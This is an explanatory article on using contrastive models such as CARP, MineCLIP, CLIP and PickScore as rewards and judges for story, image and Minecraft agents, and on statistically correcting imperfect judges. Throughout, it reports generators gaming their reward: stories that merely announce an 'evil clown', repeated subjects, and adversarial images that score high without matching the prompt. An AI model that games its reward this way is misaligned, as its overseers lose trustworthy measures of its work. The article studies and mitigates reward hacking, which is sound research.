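To find criteria that CARP could distinguish, the researchers grouped the critiques in its training data. They reduced each critique's embedding from 2,048 numbers to two and ran an algorithm that looks for dense clusters. It found 91 clusters but left half of the critiques unassigned. The researchers read samples from each cluster, dropped the unclear ones, merged duplicates and named the rest. Some names describe faults in the writing, such as "info-dump" and "abrupt transition". Many others are subjects, such as horses, food, and trains and tracks, so CARP's embeddings record what a critique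 is about as well as what the reviewer thought.

The researchers chose six clusters that were far apart in meaning and in the embedding space: family, music, accidents, religion, imagery and fighting. For each, they selected 1,000 passages whose critiques lay close to the cluster's centre. They trained CARP CoOp, a version of CARP in which learned vectors replace the written description. All the labels share some of these vectors, and each label also has one of its own. Training adjusts the vectors so that passages get the right label. A user can no longer type in a new criterion, but the reward becomes the probability of one of the six labels, which varies more than a raw cosine similarity.

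A second version covered three moral labels for the main character: good, neutral and evil. CARP's reviews don't discuss morals, so the researchers had the language model GPT-J write and label short stories based on an existing collection. This gave them 17,157 labelled examples, though about 1,000 per label were enough. Having equal numbers of examples per label mattered for the topics, because with unbalanced data the model favoured the common labels and gave weak rewards for the rest.

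### What readers thought of the stories

Castricato and colleagues used human readers instead of CARP to grade the finished generators. They recruited 25 people through Prolific, each of whom read 44 short passages and chose the best-fitting label for each from a list of six topics or three moral labels. The table shows how often readers chose the generator's target label. GeDi is a method that uses a classifier to steer a model's word choices as it writes, and GPT-NeoX is a language model with 20 billion parameters.

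| Generator | Topics | Moral labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| GPT-2 steered by GeDi | 0.371 | 0.561 |
| GPT-NeoX with the criterion in its prompt | 0.489 | 0.460 |
| GPT-2 trained on plain CARP | 0.533 | 0.506 |
| GPT-2 trained on CARP CoOp | 0.615 | 0.675 |

Both versions of CARP were useful rewards, since training on either made a small model's criteria easier to recognise than those of a model more than 20 times its size. The advantage of the learned descriptions is less certain. The 25 readers gave 1,100 answers, so each topic figure is based on about 180 answers, and the gap between 0.615 and 0.533 could be due to chance. The gap for moral labels is larger, but CARP CoOp, unlike plain CARP, had learned from labelled examples of good and evil characters.

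The topics were also favourable, because Castricato and colleagues used six of the clearest and best-separated clusters. They call their results an "upper-bound" of sorts for this reason. They expect that training on all 91 clusters would leave CARP's embeddings much as they were. An editor training a generator to write less abrupt endings would therefore probably see a smaller benefit than the table suggests.

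The stories printed in the paper show signs that the generator exploited the judge. Of the ten "good" stories from the generator trained on plain CARP, four are about homeless men and a fifth mentions a homeless shelter. The generator seems to have found a subject that scored well and repeated it, although kindness to a homeless man is a reasonable subject for a story about a good person. Three of its five "evil" stories use the word "evil", and two of those open by saying that the story was about an evil clown or an evil man, which matches the description without showing anyone doing wrong.

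The printed stories from CARP CoOp don't have these two patterns, but they have others. In five of the eight stories about fighting, one character punches another, including one that begins, "And so, the angel punched me in the face."

If CARP had graded the stories, it would probably have counted the announcement of an evil clown as a success. Human readers are a much better check, but a reader who has to choose between good, neutral and evil will also label that story "evil". The test measured whether readers could recognise the criterion, so a generator could do well on it with repetitive or clumsy stories. Asking the same readers which of two stories they would rather read would have tested quality as well.

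### MineCLIP as both reward and grader

Fan and colleagues relied more heavily on their judge, MineCLIP. They used its score as the only reward for agents learning four "creative" Minecraft tasks, such as digging a hole, and then used MineCLIP to judge whether the trained agents had succeeded. By that measure, agents trained with the transformer version of MineCLIP laid a carpet in 97.6% of attempts and found an ocean in 33.4%.

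MineCLIP's F1 of at least 97 on these tasks was measured on episodes that people had picked, whereas training favours episodes that MineCLIP scores highly for any reason. Fan and colleagues also saved the highest-scoring episodes and trained the agents to imitate them. If MineCLIP had overrated an episode, the agents would have copied the behaviour that caused the error, and MineCLIP would then have classified the copies as successes.

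The game itself checked success on the eight other tasks. Agents trained with the transformer version of MineCLIP and a bonus for real success sheared a sheep in 12% of attempts, compared with 52% for agents trained on a hand-written reward. The MineCLIP agents did better at hunting cows and about as well at milking them. The creative tasks had no such check, so a failure that MineCLIP scored as a success would not appear in the results.

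There is some evidence against a strong bias. The transformer version graded all the agents, and it didn't always pass its own more often. In the task of finding a Nether portal, it passed 89.8% of attempts by agents trained with the version that averages frames, but only 37.4% of attempts by agents trained with the transformer version. However, both versions learned from the same videos and started from the same CLIP model, so they may make the same mistakes. The simplest way to find out would be for people to watch a random sample of the trained agents' episodes.

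### When the score rises and people disagree

*GLIDE* (2021) is an early paper that compares a contrastive model's scores with human opinion on images steered by such scores. GLIDE is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to create an image. With CLIP guidance, each step also changes the image to raise its CLIP score for the prompt. Classifier-free guidance compares the generator's predictions with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference, so it doesn't use CLIP.

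CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did, but people preferred the images from classifier-free guidance, both for their quality and for how well they matched the prompt. In Elo scores, which are calculated from wins in paired comparisons, classifier-free guidance got 82.7 for quality and 110.9 for matching the prompt, while CLIP guidance got −73.2 and 29.3. On the usual Elo scale, people would choose classifier-free guidance about 71% of the time for quality and 62% for matching the prompt.

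*GLIDE*'s explanation is that CLIP guidance produced adversarial examples, images with features that raise a model's score without making people think they match the prompt better. A researcher who looked only at CLIP scores would have picked CLIP guidance, the worse method.

Newer generators and judges have the same problem. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained the image model FLUX.2-dev using PickScore, the version of CLIP tuned on people's choices between images, as the reward. PickScore kept rising during training, but image quality soon levelled off and then fell. The same happened with their own reward model, trained on about 5 million human votes, so a large amount of preference data doesn't prevent over-optimisation.

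### Training runs without visible over-optimisation

Training on a contrastive score can improve true performance. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* trained agents in a simulated house and on a simulated Android phone, using only pass or fail verdicts from CLIP. The simulators recorded whether the agents had really reached their goals, but the agents never received this information. True success rose with CLIP's reward and never fell while that reward kept rising. A steady gap remained between the two because CLIP passed some failures.

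The researchers limit this finding to their training budget, and longer training might have exposed a flaw. The setting probably helped too, because an agent on a phone can only move between screens the phone can show, whereas an image generator can change every pixel and has many more ways to produce an adversarial example. As the CLIP models grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they judged recorded episodes more accurately, and agents trained on their verdicts succeeded more often.

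Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, report no reward hacking with their method, SRPO, even though they used three CLIP-based judges as rewards: CLIP itself, PickScore and HPSv2.1. SRPO scores each image against two versions of the prompt, one with a wanted word such as "realistic" and one with an unwanted word. The reward is the difference,

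r(x) = f(x) · (C₁ − C₂)

where f(x) is the image's embedding and C₁ and C₂ are the embeddings of the two prompts. If the judge likes reddish images whatever the prompt, that preference raises both scores and largely cancels out. A preference that depends on the words doesn't cancel.

SRPO also trains the generator on the early steps of removing noise, which set an image's overall structure. When Shen and colleagues trained on only the last steps, which add colour and texture, raters found many more images that were too smooth, too saturated or lacking in detail. In their main human evaluation, SRPO raised the share of images rated excellent overall from 5.3% to 29.4%. But the training took only ten minutes on 32 processors, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that a much longer run would also avoid it.

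### A penalty for drifting from the original model

The most common remedy is to make the generator pay for moving away from its original behaviour. Wang and colleagues give the usual objective for language models, in which training maximises

average score − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the original generator, π is the new one, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the outputs they produce. A larger β keeps the new generator closer to the old one. The best possible solution multiplies the original probability of each output y by an amount that depends on its score r(y):

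π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Applying this to the fox pictures shows how sensitive the result is to β.

| β | Average score | Good pictures | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.261 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.046 | 0.276 | 40% | 6% |
| 0.023 | 0.300 | 53% | 23% |
| 0.0115 | 0.339 | 20% | 79% |

Halving β from 0.046 to 0.023 helps, but halving it again cancels the whole gain. The penalty applies to any change in the generator, whether it makes the pictures better or worse, so it can slow over-optimisation but doesn't distinguish a picture of a fox from a picture of a sign. Castricato and colleagues used such a penalty, and it didn't prevent collapse on some criteria. The user has to choose β by looking at the outputs, because the score is always highest at the smallest value.

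Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing the penalty in *AR-GRPO*. They trained image generators on a mixture of CLIP, HPSv2 and other scores. For a small generator that draws 1,000 kinds of object, they measured recall, meaning how much of the variety in real photographs the generated images cover. Recall fell from 0.46 to 0.40 after training with the penalty, and to 0.32 without it. The generated images also differed more from real ones overall. The penalty reduced the loss of variety but did not prevent it.

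*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea without retraining the generator. It studies methods that repeatedly adjust a diffusion model's random starting noise so that the finished image scores higher. One existing method, DNO, limits how far the noise may move, but even a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture. When DNO optimised a picture of a fly for an aesthetic score, it produced a high-scoring image with no fly in it. MIRA instead penalises an estimate of how far the images have moved from what the generator would normally produce.

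MIRA's images had lower aesthetic scores than DNO's, but 100 human participants preferred MIRA's in 80.3% of comparisons. The aesthetic score ignores the prompt, so it doesn't reward the generator for keeping the fly. People preferred MIRA in only 55.75% of comparisons when the test used a newer generator and HPSv2, which does compare the image with the prompt. The penalty may therefore matter less when the judge already measures how well the image matches the prompt.

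Best-of-n is a simple alternative because it only selects from the original generator's outputs. When Zhai and colleagues gave MIRA and best-of-n the same computing time to raise the aesthetic score, GPT-4o chose MIRA's images over the best of 50 from the original generator in only 53% of comparisons. MIRA's lead was much larger for very dark or bright pictures, which the original generator rarely produces. For ordinary requests, picking the best of a modest batch may be good enough.

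### Coarser rewards

A generator can exploit a cosine reward by raising it a little at a time, and a coarser reward removes the benefit of those small gains. Yuan and colleagues converted each CLIP and HPSv2 score into one of three values: 0.5, 1 or 1.5. An image whose cosine rises from 0.27 to 0.28 may then get no extra reward.

The evidence for this remedy is weak. Yuan and colleagues used the coarse values alongside the original scores, so small gains still increased the reward, and they didn't test the change separately. Over-optimisation still occurred, with the reward growing late in training while the images got worse. They therefore stopped training early, evaluating the object generators after 100 steps and the generators that follow written prompts after 300.

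Coarser rewards can also put every image in a batch in the same band, in which case the generator learns nothing from that batch, much like the story generators that received only middling scores from CARP. An output that exploits the judge strongly enough to reach the top band still gets the full reward.

### Rubric checks and vetoes

Another approach checks directly for what the contrastive score misses. Ban and colleagues used a language model to turn 10,000 prompts into about 182,000 yes-or-no questions about the requested content. During training, a generative judge answered the questions for each image, and the share of "yes" answers became part of the reward. Further questions checked for unwanted additions, but only when the prompt required strict adherence. For example, a picture of a country road in an Impressionist style can reasonably include flowers, and penalising them would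 make the pictures needlessly plain.

The researchers then studied 205 failures of the resulting model and found two recurring faults. It added garbled writing that nobody had asked for, and it made pictures look like photographs when the prompt had specified another style. For each fault, they added a detector that can veto the reward from the preference model. If z is that reward, measured relative to the average, the new value is

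z′ = z − v · max(z, 0)

where v is 1 if a detector finds the fault and 0 otherwise. A faulty image with z = 1.2 gets 0, while one with z = −0.5 stays at −0.5. An image without the fault gets no bonus, so the generator gains nothing by learning to please the detector.

The table shows how often two generative judges preferred the trained model's image to the original model's, with PickScore as the preference reward. Each figure is for the best of five checkpoints.

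| Reward used in training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore alone | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Checks for requested content alone | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| PickScore and checks for requested content | 57.7% | 53.7% |
| The same, with checks for unwanted additions | 58.1% | 61.1% |
| The same, with vetoes | 57.1% | 58.5% |
| Average of the weights of the last two models | 62.6% | 62.3% |

PickScore and the content checks were each poor rewards alone but worked well together. Training only on the checks made pictures lose detail and style, because the questions don't cover whether a picture is attractive. The vetoes didn't raise the overall win rate, although the model trained with them won more often on clean text and faithfulness to the prompt. When the researchers replaced the vetoes with a reward for passing the detectors, Gemini's win rate fell from 57.1% to 41.9%.

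People confirmed the overall gain in blind votes on a public website. A FLUX.2 model trained with the full method reached an Elo score of 1,202, compared with 1,133 for the original, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. But detectors only cover faults that someone has already noticed. Further training may produce new ones, so people still have to check the images.

### Several judges in one reward

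Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes, because an image that exploits one judge will then score poorly with another. Yuan and colleagues combined three kinds of score: CLIP and HPSv2 for how well the image matches the prompt, a measure of image quality, and a generative judge's score for realism. They tested the results on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check whether the generated images contain what the prompt asked for.

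The original model scored 0.306 on GenEval. Training on all three kinds of score raised this to 0.324, while leaving out any one of them lowered it to between 0.225 and 0.260. The gain from all three is small, but the drops suggest that each kind of score helped keep training from making the model worse.

Judges with a common origin offer less protection. Ban and colleagues also trained FLUX.2-dev with an existing method that relies mainly on PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, all built on CLIP. Gemini preferred the resulting images to the original model's only 29% of the time, compared with 46.1% after training on PickScore alone. Using three related judges didn't prevent the decline, though the mixture may not be the whole cause, since the training methods differed in other ways.

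Opposite biases don't always cancel out when two judges are combined. According to Shen and colleagues, HPSv2.1 gives higher scores to oversaturated images and CLIPScore gives higher scores to underexposed ones. Combining the two scores produced a compromise between these faults instead of removing both.

### Held-out judges with the same blind spots

A held-out judge's scores are not used in training, so the generator cannot directly learn to exploit its errors. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the held-out judge's score falls, the generator has probably been over-optimised for the training judge. A rise in both scores is harder to interpret, because the two judges may share the same errors.

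Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with several methods, then measured the results with other judges and human raters. ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DanceGRPO are earlier training methods. ImageReward is another model trained on human preferences.

| Training method | HPSv2.1, used in training | PickScore, held out | ImageReward, held out | Rated excellent overall by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
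| None | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.178 | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 3.7% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.118 | 29.4% |

With the three earlier methods, both held-out scores rose while human ratings fell, although the small drop for DRaFT-LV could be chance. Anyone who had used PickScore or ImageReward to confirm the gain in HPSv2.1 would have drawn the wrong conclusion. SRPO scored below all three methods on ImageReward and only slightly above them on PickScore, so neither score reflected how much people preferred it. Shen and colleagues developed SRPO and ran the human evaluation themselves, but this doesn't explain why the other methods' scores rose while their ratings fell.

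PickScore is a natural check on a generator trained on HPSv2 because the two models learned from different people's preferences, but both started from the same version of CLIP, ViT-H/14. Wu and colleagues chose CLIP for HPSv2 because what it had already learned about images and text can help predict preferences. Errors from that earlier training, such as a bias toward written words, may remain in both models after tuning.

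A generative judge from another developer is a better choice, especially if it processes the image and the prompt together, but it doesn't replace human raters. When Ban and colleagues tested PickScore as the only reward, Gemini rated the trained model slightly worse than the original, and GPT-5.4 rated it slightly better. Such disagreement between held-out judges about whether training helped is a good reason to collect human ratings.

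### Human grading during and after training

People can't tell from the training score when to stop, so they should look at outputs from several points in the run. At each point, they can compare the trained generator's outputs with the original generator's for the same prompts, without knowing which is which. With 100 prompts and one comparison for each, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a win rate above 60% is reasonable evidence of an improvement.

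The graded outputs should be a random sample of what the generator produces. A few of the highest-scoring outputs should be checked separately, because they are the most likely to contain a new exploit and checking them is an easy way to find faults such as garbled writing before they spread. They shouldn't count towards the win rate unless users will also receive only the top scorers.

Raters should judge each output as a whole as well as how well it matches the criterion. They also need to see many outputs together to notice repetition. A story about a homeless man looks normal on its own, even if three others in the same batch of ten are also about a homeless man.

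## Reporting results from a judge that makes mistakes

People can grade only a sample of what a generator produces, so a published success rate is often based on the judge's verdicts alone, and it can be far off. In the earlier example of rare successes, a judge that was right about 90% of successes and 90% of failures passed 14% of outputs when only 5% had succeeded. If the judge's error rates are known, simple arithmetic recovers the 5% from the 14%. The difficulty is that error rates measured on one generator may not apply to the next.

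### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of successes that the judge passes. Specificity is the share of failures that it fails. If θ is the true success rate, then

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

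θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04/0.80, or 5%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for language models used as judges. It shows that an uncorrected success rate is too high when few outputs succeed and too low when most do, which makes weak generators look better than they are and strong ones look worse. For a judge with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.90, the error changes direction at a true success rate of 50%.

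The corrected rate has a wider margin of error than the observed one because the error rates are estimates too. If n is the number of judged outputs, m₁ the number of known successes used to measure sensitivity (Se) and m₀ the number of known failures used to measure specificity (Sp), the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)

where p is the observed rate. With 1,000 judged outputs and 100 labelled examples of each kind, the 5% has a margin of 7.5 percentage points, so the data are consistent with no successes at all. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a small pilot sample and then labelling more of whichever kind matters most. In this case, their rule calls for about 172 failures and 28 successes, which narrows the margin to 6 points.

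The labelled sample can also bias the correction. The earlier sample of 100 outputs that the judge passed and 100 that it failed would contain about 33 successes, of which the judge passed 32, and 167 failures, of which it failed 99. Without weighting, the estimated sensitivity would be 0.97 and the estimated specificity 0.59, instead of about 0.90 for both.

### When the error rates change

Suppose a new generator makes bad pictures that are harder to spot, and the judge's specificity falls to 0.80 without anyone noticing. The true success rate is still 5%, but the observed rate rises to 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20, or 23.5%. Correcting this with the old error rates gives (0.235 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80, or about 17%. Anyone relying on that estimate would conclude that the new generator succeeds more than three times as often as the old one, when it is no better.

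This error equals the drop in specificity times the share of failures, divided by sensitivity + specificity − 1. The divisor, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. The unnoticed drop added 12 points with a J of 0.80 and would add 24 with a J of 0.40.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which the correction made the estimate worse. Mistral Large judged answers by two other language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so a single pair of error rates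 fitted neither model. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

Checking whether J differs between two generators can give a useful warning, but it can miss smaller problems. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in J was consistent with zero. With the shared correction, Gemma still appeared 8.9 points less accurate, and the interval for that gap excluded zero.

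One safeguard is to report the true rate as a range. If the specificity could be from 0.80 to 0.90, an observed rate of 23.5% means a true rate between 5% and 17%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach, estimating the true rate under constraints on how bad the judge can be.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them go further. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large set of N outputs that only the judge has graded with a small random sample of n outputs that people have graded too. If f(x) is the judge's verdict on output x, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and y is the human verdict, the estimate is

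θ = (average of f over the N outputs) − (average of f − y over the n labelled outputs)

The second average measures how much the judge overstates success, and subtracting it removes the bias. The 95% interval is

θ ± 1.96 × √[ Var(f − y)/n + Var(f)/N ]

For example, a judge might pass 55% of 10,000 pictures. People then label another 200 pictures, drawn at random from the same generator and prompts. They agree with the judge on 90 passes and 90 failures, while the judge wrongly passes 14 pictures and wrongly fails 6. The judge therefore overstates the pass rate by an average of (14 − 6)/200, or 4 points, so the corrected estimate is 51%. The variance of f − y is 20/200 − 0.04², or 0.098, and the margin of error is 4.5 points. The human labels alone would give 48% with a margin of 6.9 points, and reducing that margin to 4.5 points would take about 480 labels.

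The judge doesn't always help. When only 5% of outputs succeed, human verdicts vary little because they are nearly all failures, whereas a judge with 10% errors adds a lot of noise. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts an adjustable weight λ:

θ = (average of y) + λ × (average of f over the N outputs − average of f over the n labelled outputs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge. The best value is Cov(y, f) / [(1 + n/N) Var(f)], which the user estimates from the labelled sample.

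The table gives the margins of error, in percentage points, for a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. Each method uses 200 random human labels, and all but the first also use 10,000 judge verdicts.

| Method | Half of outputs succeed | 5% of outputs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| PPI++ | 4.2 | 2.6 |

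Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples the original method always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen, and that for pass or fail verdicts no method can beat PPI++ with the best λ. Lee and colleagues work out when Rogan-Gladen beats human labels alone. By their formula, it does so for the judge in the table only when the generator being graded succeeds between 17% and 83% of the time. They tested seven language models as judges of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for Rogan-Gladen to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier task.

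*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives that, when judge verdicts are plentiful, the share of human labels PPI++ saves is roughly the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the labels, and saving half takes a correlation of about 0.7. With the judge in the table, PPI++ saves about 63% of the labels when half of outputs succeed and 25% when 5% do.

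*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can save more than half the labels. This limit matters most for the newest generators. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, applied the method to comparing machine translation systems. In place of a single verdict, they used the difference between two systems' scores on the same sentence. When they relied only on GEMBA, a language-model judge, their 95% intervals contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Adding human labels through PPI++ brought that share close to 95% and gave narrower intervals than the labels alone. The usual interval can be too narrow when there are very few labels, so they offer a permutation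 test for such cases.

### Using the corrections with a contrastive judge

These studies tested language-model judges and measures of translation quality, but the mathematics doesn't depend on how a judge reaches its verdict. Prediction-powered inference also works with raw scores. A user can use cosines such as 0.22 or 0.30 for f and human ratings from 1 to 5 for y, because λ adjusts for the different scales. A judge with no pass mark, such as CLIPScore, can therefore reduce the number of human ratings needed. When comparing two generators, the size of that reduction depends on how closely the differences between the judge's scores correlate with the differences between people's ratings on the same prompt. CLIPScore picked the image people preferred in only 51% of Hu and colleagues' difficult pairs, so it would probably reduce the number of ratings needed very little on such pairs.

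The two corrections require different things to stay constant. Rogan-Gladen assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed since people labelled the examples, but the success rate can change. Prediction-powered inference assumes nothing about the judge's accuracy, but the labelled outputs must come from the same mix as the unlabelled ones. The table shows what happens when a user applies old labels to a new generator. The judge's sensitivity and specificity both start at 0.90.

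| Change since the labelling | Observed rate | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered inference | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate falls from 50% to 5% | 14% | 5% | 14% | 5% |
| Specificity falls to 0.80, success rate stays at 5% | 23.5% | 17% | 14.5% | 5% |

Rogan-Gladen handles the first change and neither method handles the second. New labels from the new generator fix both.

Constant error rates are a strong assumption for a contrastive judge, even when the generator stays the same, because the judge's accuracy depends so much on the description. Suppose its specificity is 0.95 for prompts about color and 0.70 for prompts about counting. If 80% of the bad pictures come from color prompts and the rest from counting prompts, the overall specificity is 0.90. If a later test has more counting prompts, and only 40% of the bad pictures come from color prompts, the overall specificity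 falls to 0.80, the same drop as in the earlier example. Measuring the error rates separately for each kind of prompt avoids relying on a fixed mix of prompts.

As with any test of the judge, the user has to finalize the descriptions, alternatives and threshold before looking at the labels used for the correction.

### GenEval and better image generators

The 2023 benchmark GenEval shows how far an automatic score can move away from human judgment. Its 553 prompts specify objects, numbers, colors and positions. The detector MaskFormer, trained on COCO photographs, finds the objects in each generated image, and CLIP identifies their colors. When GenEval came out, its judgments matched people's on 83% of images.

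In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 23,226 human annotations of images from eight generators. The first two columns of numbers in the table give the share of images that GenEval accepted and the share that people accepted. For comparison, the last column gives the calculated score that each generator would get from a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were always 0.84.

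| Generator | GenEval | People | Judge with fixed error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 44.9 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 54.5 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 68.4 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 75.6 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 79.3 |

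GenEval's scores were within about 3 points of human judgments for the two oldest generators, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. Papers often report gains of 2 or 3 points on this benchmark, so an error of that size can easily mask a real gain or produce a false one. The error also made it harder to see that the test had become too easy. When the generators received longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, people accepted at least 94.8% of the images from Flux.1-dev and from each of the last three generators in the table.

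Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and attribute it to changes in how generated images look. COCO's dining tables, for example, usually appear from above with chairs or people around them, and the detector can miss a table shown differently. But every GenEval score is within 4 points of the value in the last column, so much of the growing gap could have appeared even if the judge's error rates had never changed. At constant error rates, the judge wrongly passes fewer images and wrongly fails more as generators improve, because more of the images are good.

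Fixed error rates can't explain why people rated Gemini and Qwen-Image almost equally when their GenEval scores differ by 6 points. Kamath and colleagues found better evidence of drift in newer judges. They tested VQAScore with three vision-language models released between August 2024 and September 2025, measuring how often a correct image scored higher than an incorrect one. This measure doesn't depend on how many images are correct. Each model did well on generators older than itself and progressively worse on newer ones. Asking a separate question about each object, attribute and relation reduced the decline.

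A later audit also suggests that GenEval is now wrong about most of the images it fails. *EPIC* (2026), which introduces a method for making images follow complex prompts, used GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 images that GenEval had failed, and GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them (84%). GPT-5.5 may also make mistakes, but the result fits the human study.

### When to validate again

A user should collect new human labels whenever the generator or the mix of prompts changes. They should also do so when a generator has trained on the judge's scores, because this training favours outputs that the judge overrates, and when the pass rate changes. The rise from 14% to 23.5% in the earlier example could have meant a better generator or a worse judge, and the user can't tell which from the verdicts alone.

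A change to the judge takes less work to handle. If the user switches to a new version of CLIP or rewrites a description, people's labels for the old outputs are still valid, so the user only has to rescore those outputs with the new judge. Rescoring won't reveal problems with a new generator, because the old sample doesn't include its outputs.

A routine check can be small. Suppose the specificity was 0.90 and the user labels new outputs until there are 100 failures. If the judge passed 17 or more of them, something has probably changed, because an unchanged judge would pass that many only about 2% of the time. The check would catch a drop in specificity to 0.80 about 80% of the time.

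### Ranking systems and grading single outputs

A judge can rank generators correctly and still be unreliable on individual outputs, because random errors average out. Suppose a judge correctly labels only 60% of successes and 60% of failures, and that one generator succeeds 50% of the time and another 60%. On average, the judge passes 50% of the first generator's outputs and 52% of the second's. With 10,000 outputs from each, it would rank the two correctly more than 99% of the time. With 100 from each, it would do so only about 61% of the time.

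A judge that makes mistakes on single verdicts can still compare generators consistently. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, the downloadable judge agreed with people on 83% of single verdicts, with a Cohen's κ of 0.57, while human annotators reached 95% and 0.78. Yet the benchmark's comparisons between generators stayed consistent across different judges. GenEval's ranking was also more reliable than its scores. It put 25 of the 28 possible pairs of generators in the table in the same order as people did.

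However, GenEval also made mistakes at the top of the ranking. It placed Gemini third, behind Bagel, although people accepted 5 percentage points more of Gemini's images. Averaging can't remove an error that affects one generator more than another. If the 60% judge passed only 55% of the better generator's successes, it would pass 49% of that generator's outputs and rank it last, and more outputs would only make the wrong order look more certain. A Rogan-Gladen correction that uses the same error rates for every generator can't fix the order either, because it rescales every score in the same way.

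Conversely, a judge can rank models well but give misleading scores. For GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues built a new judge that agreed with people better than VQAScore did. The new judge ranked 26 of the 28 pairs as people did, but it gave Gemini a score of 44.6, while people accepted 31.0% of its images.

The evidence therefore has to match the use. Someone choosing between generators needs to know how often the judge ranks two generators correctly, especially when they are close in quality. A publisher filtering illustrations needs the error rates for single pictures, because an average doesn't help a reader who gets the wrong picture.

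### What a report should state

Readers often get too little information to check any of this. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) surveyed 37 papers from major computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2022. Seventeen relied entirely on automatic measures, and many of the others had people grade fewer than 100 images per model. Fiedler's checklist for language-model judges asks for the error rates, how the researchers measured them, and a weaker claim when they are poor or differ between systems. For a contrastive judge, a report should state:

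- the exact model and version, including any further training
- every description, alternative and paraphrase, word for word, and the model's text limit
- the threshold and the rest of the rule that turns scores into verdicts, and which outputs the researchers used to choose them
- the validation sample, including its size and date, how the researchers drew it, which generators and prompts it covers, and how often the raters agreed with one another
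- the sensitivity and specificity for each generator, with confidence intervals, and for each important kind of prompt
- the observed rate next to the corrected one, with the method of correction and an interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates
- whether the judge, or another model built on the same encoder, helped to train the generator or select its outputs
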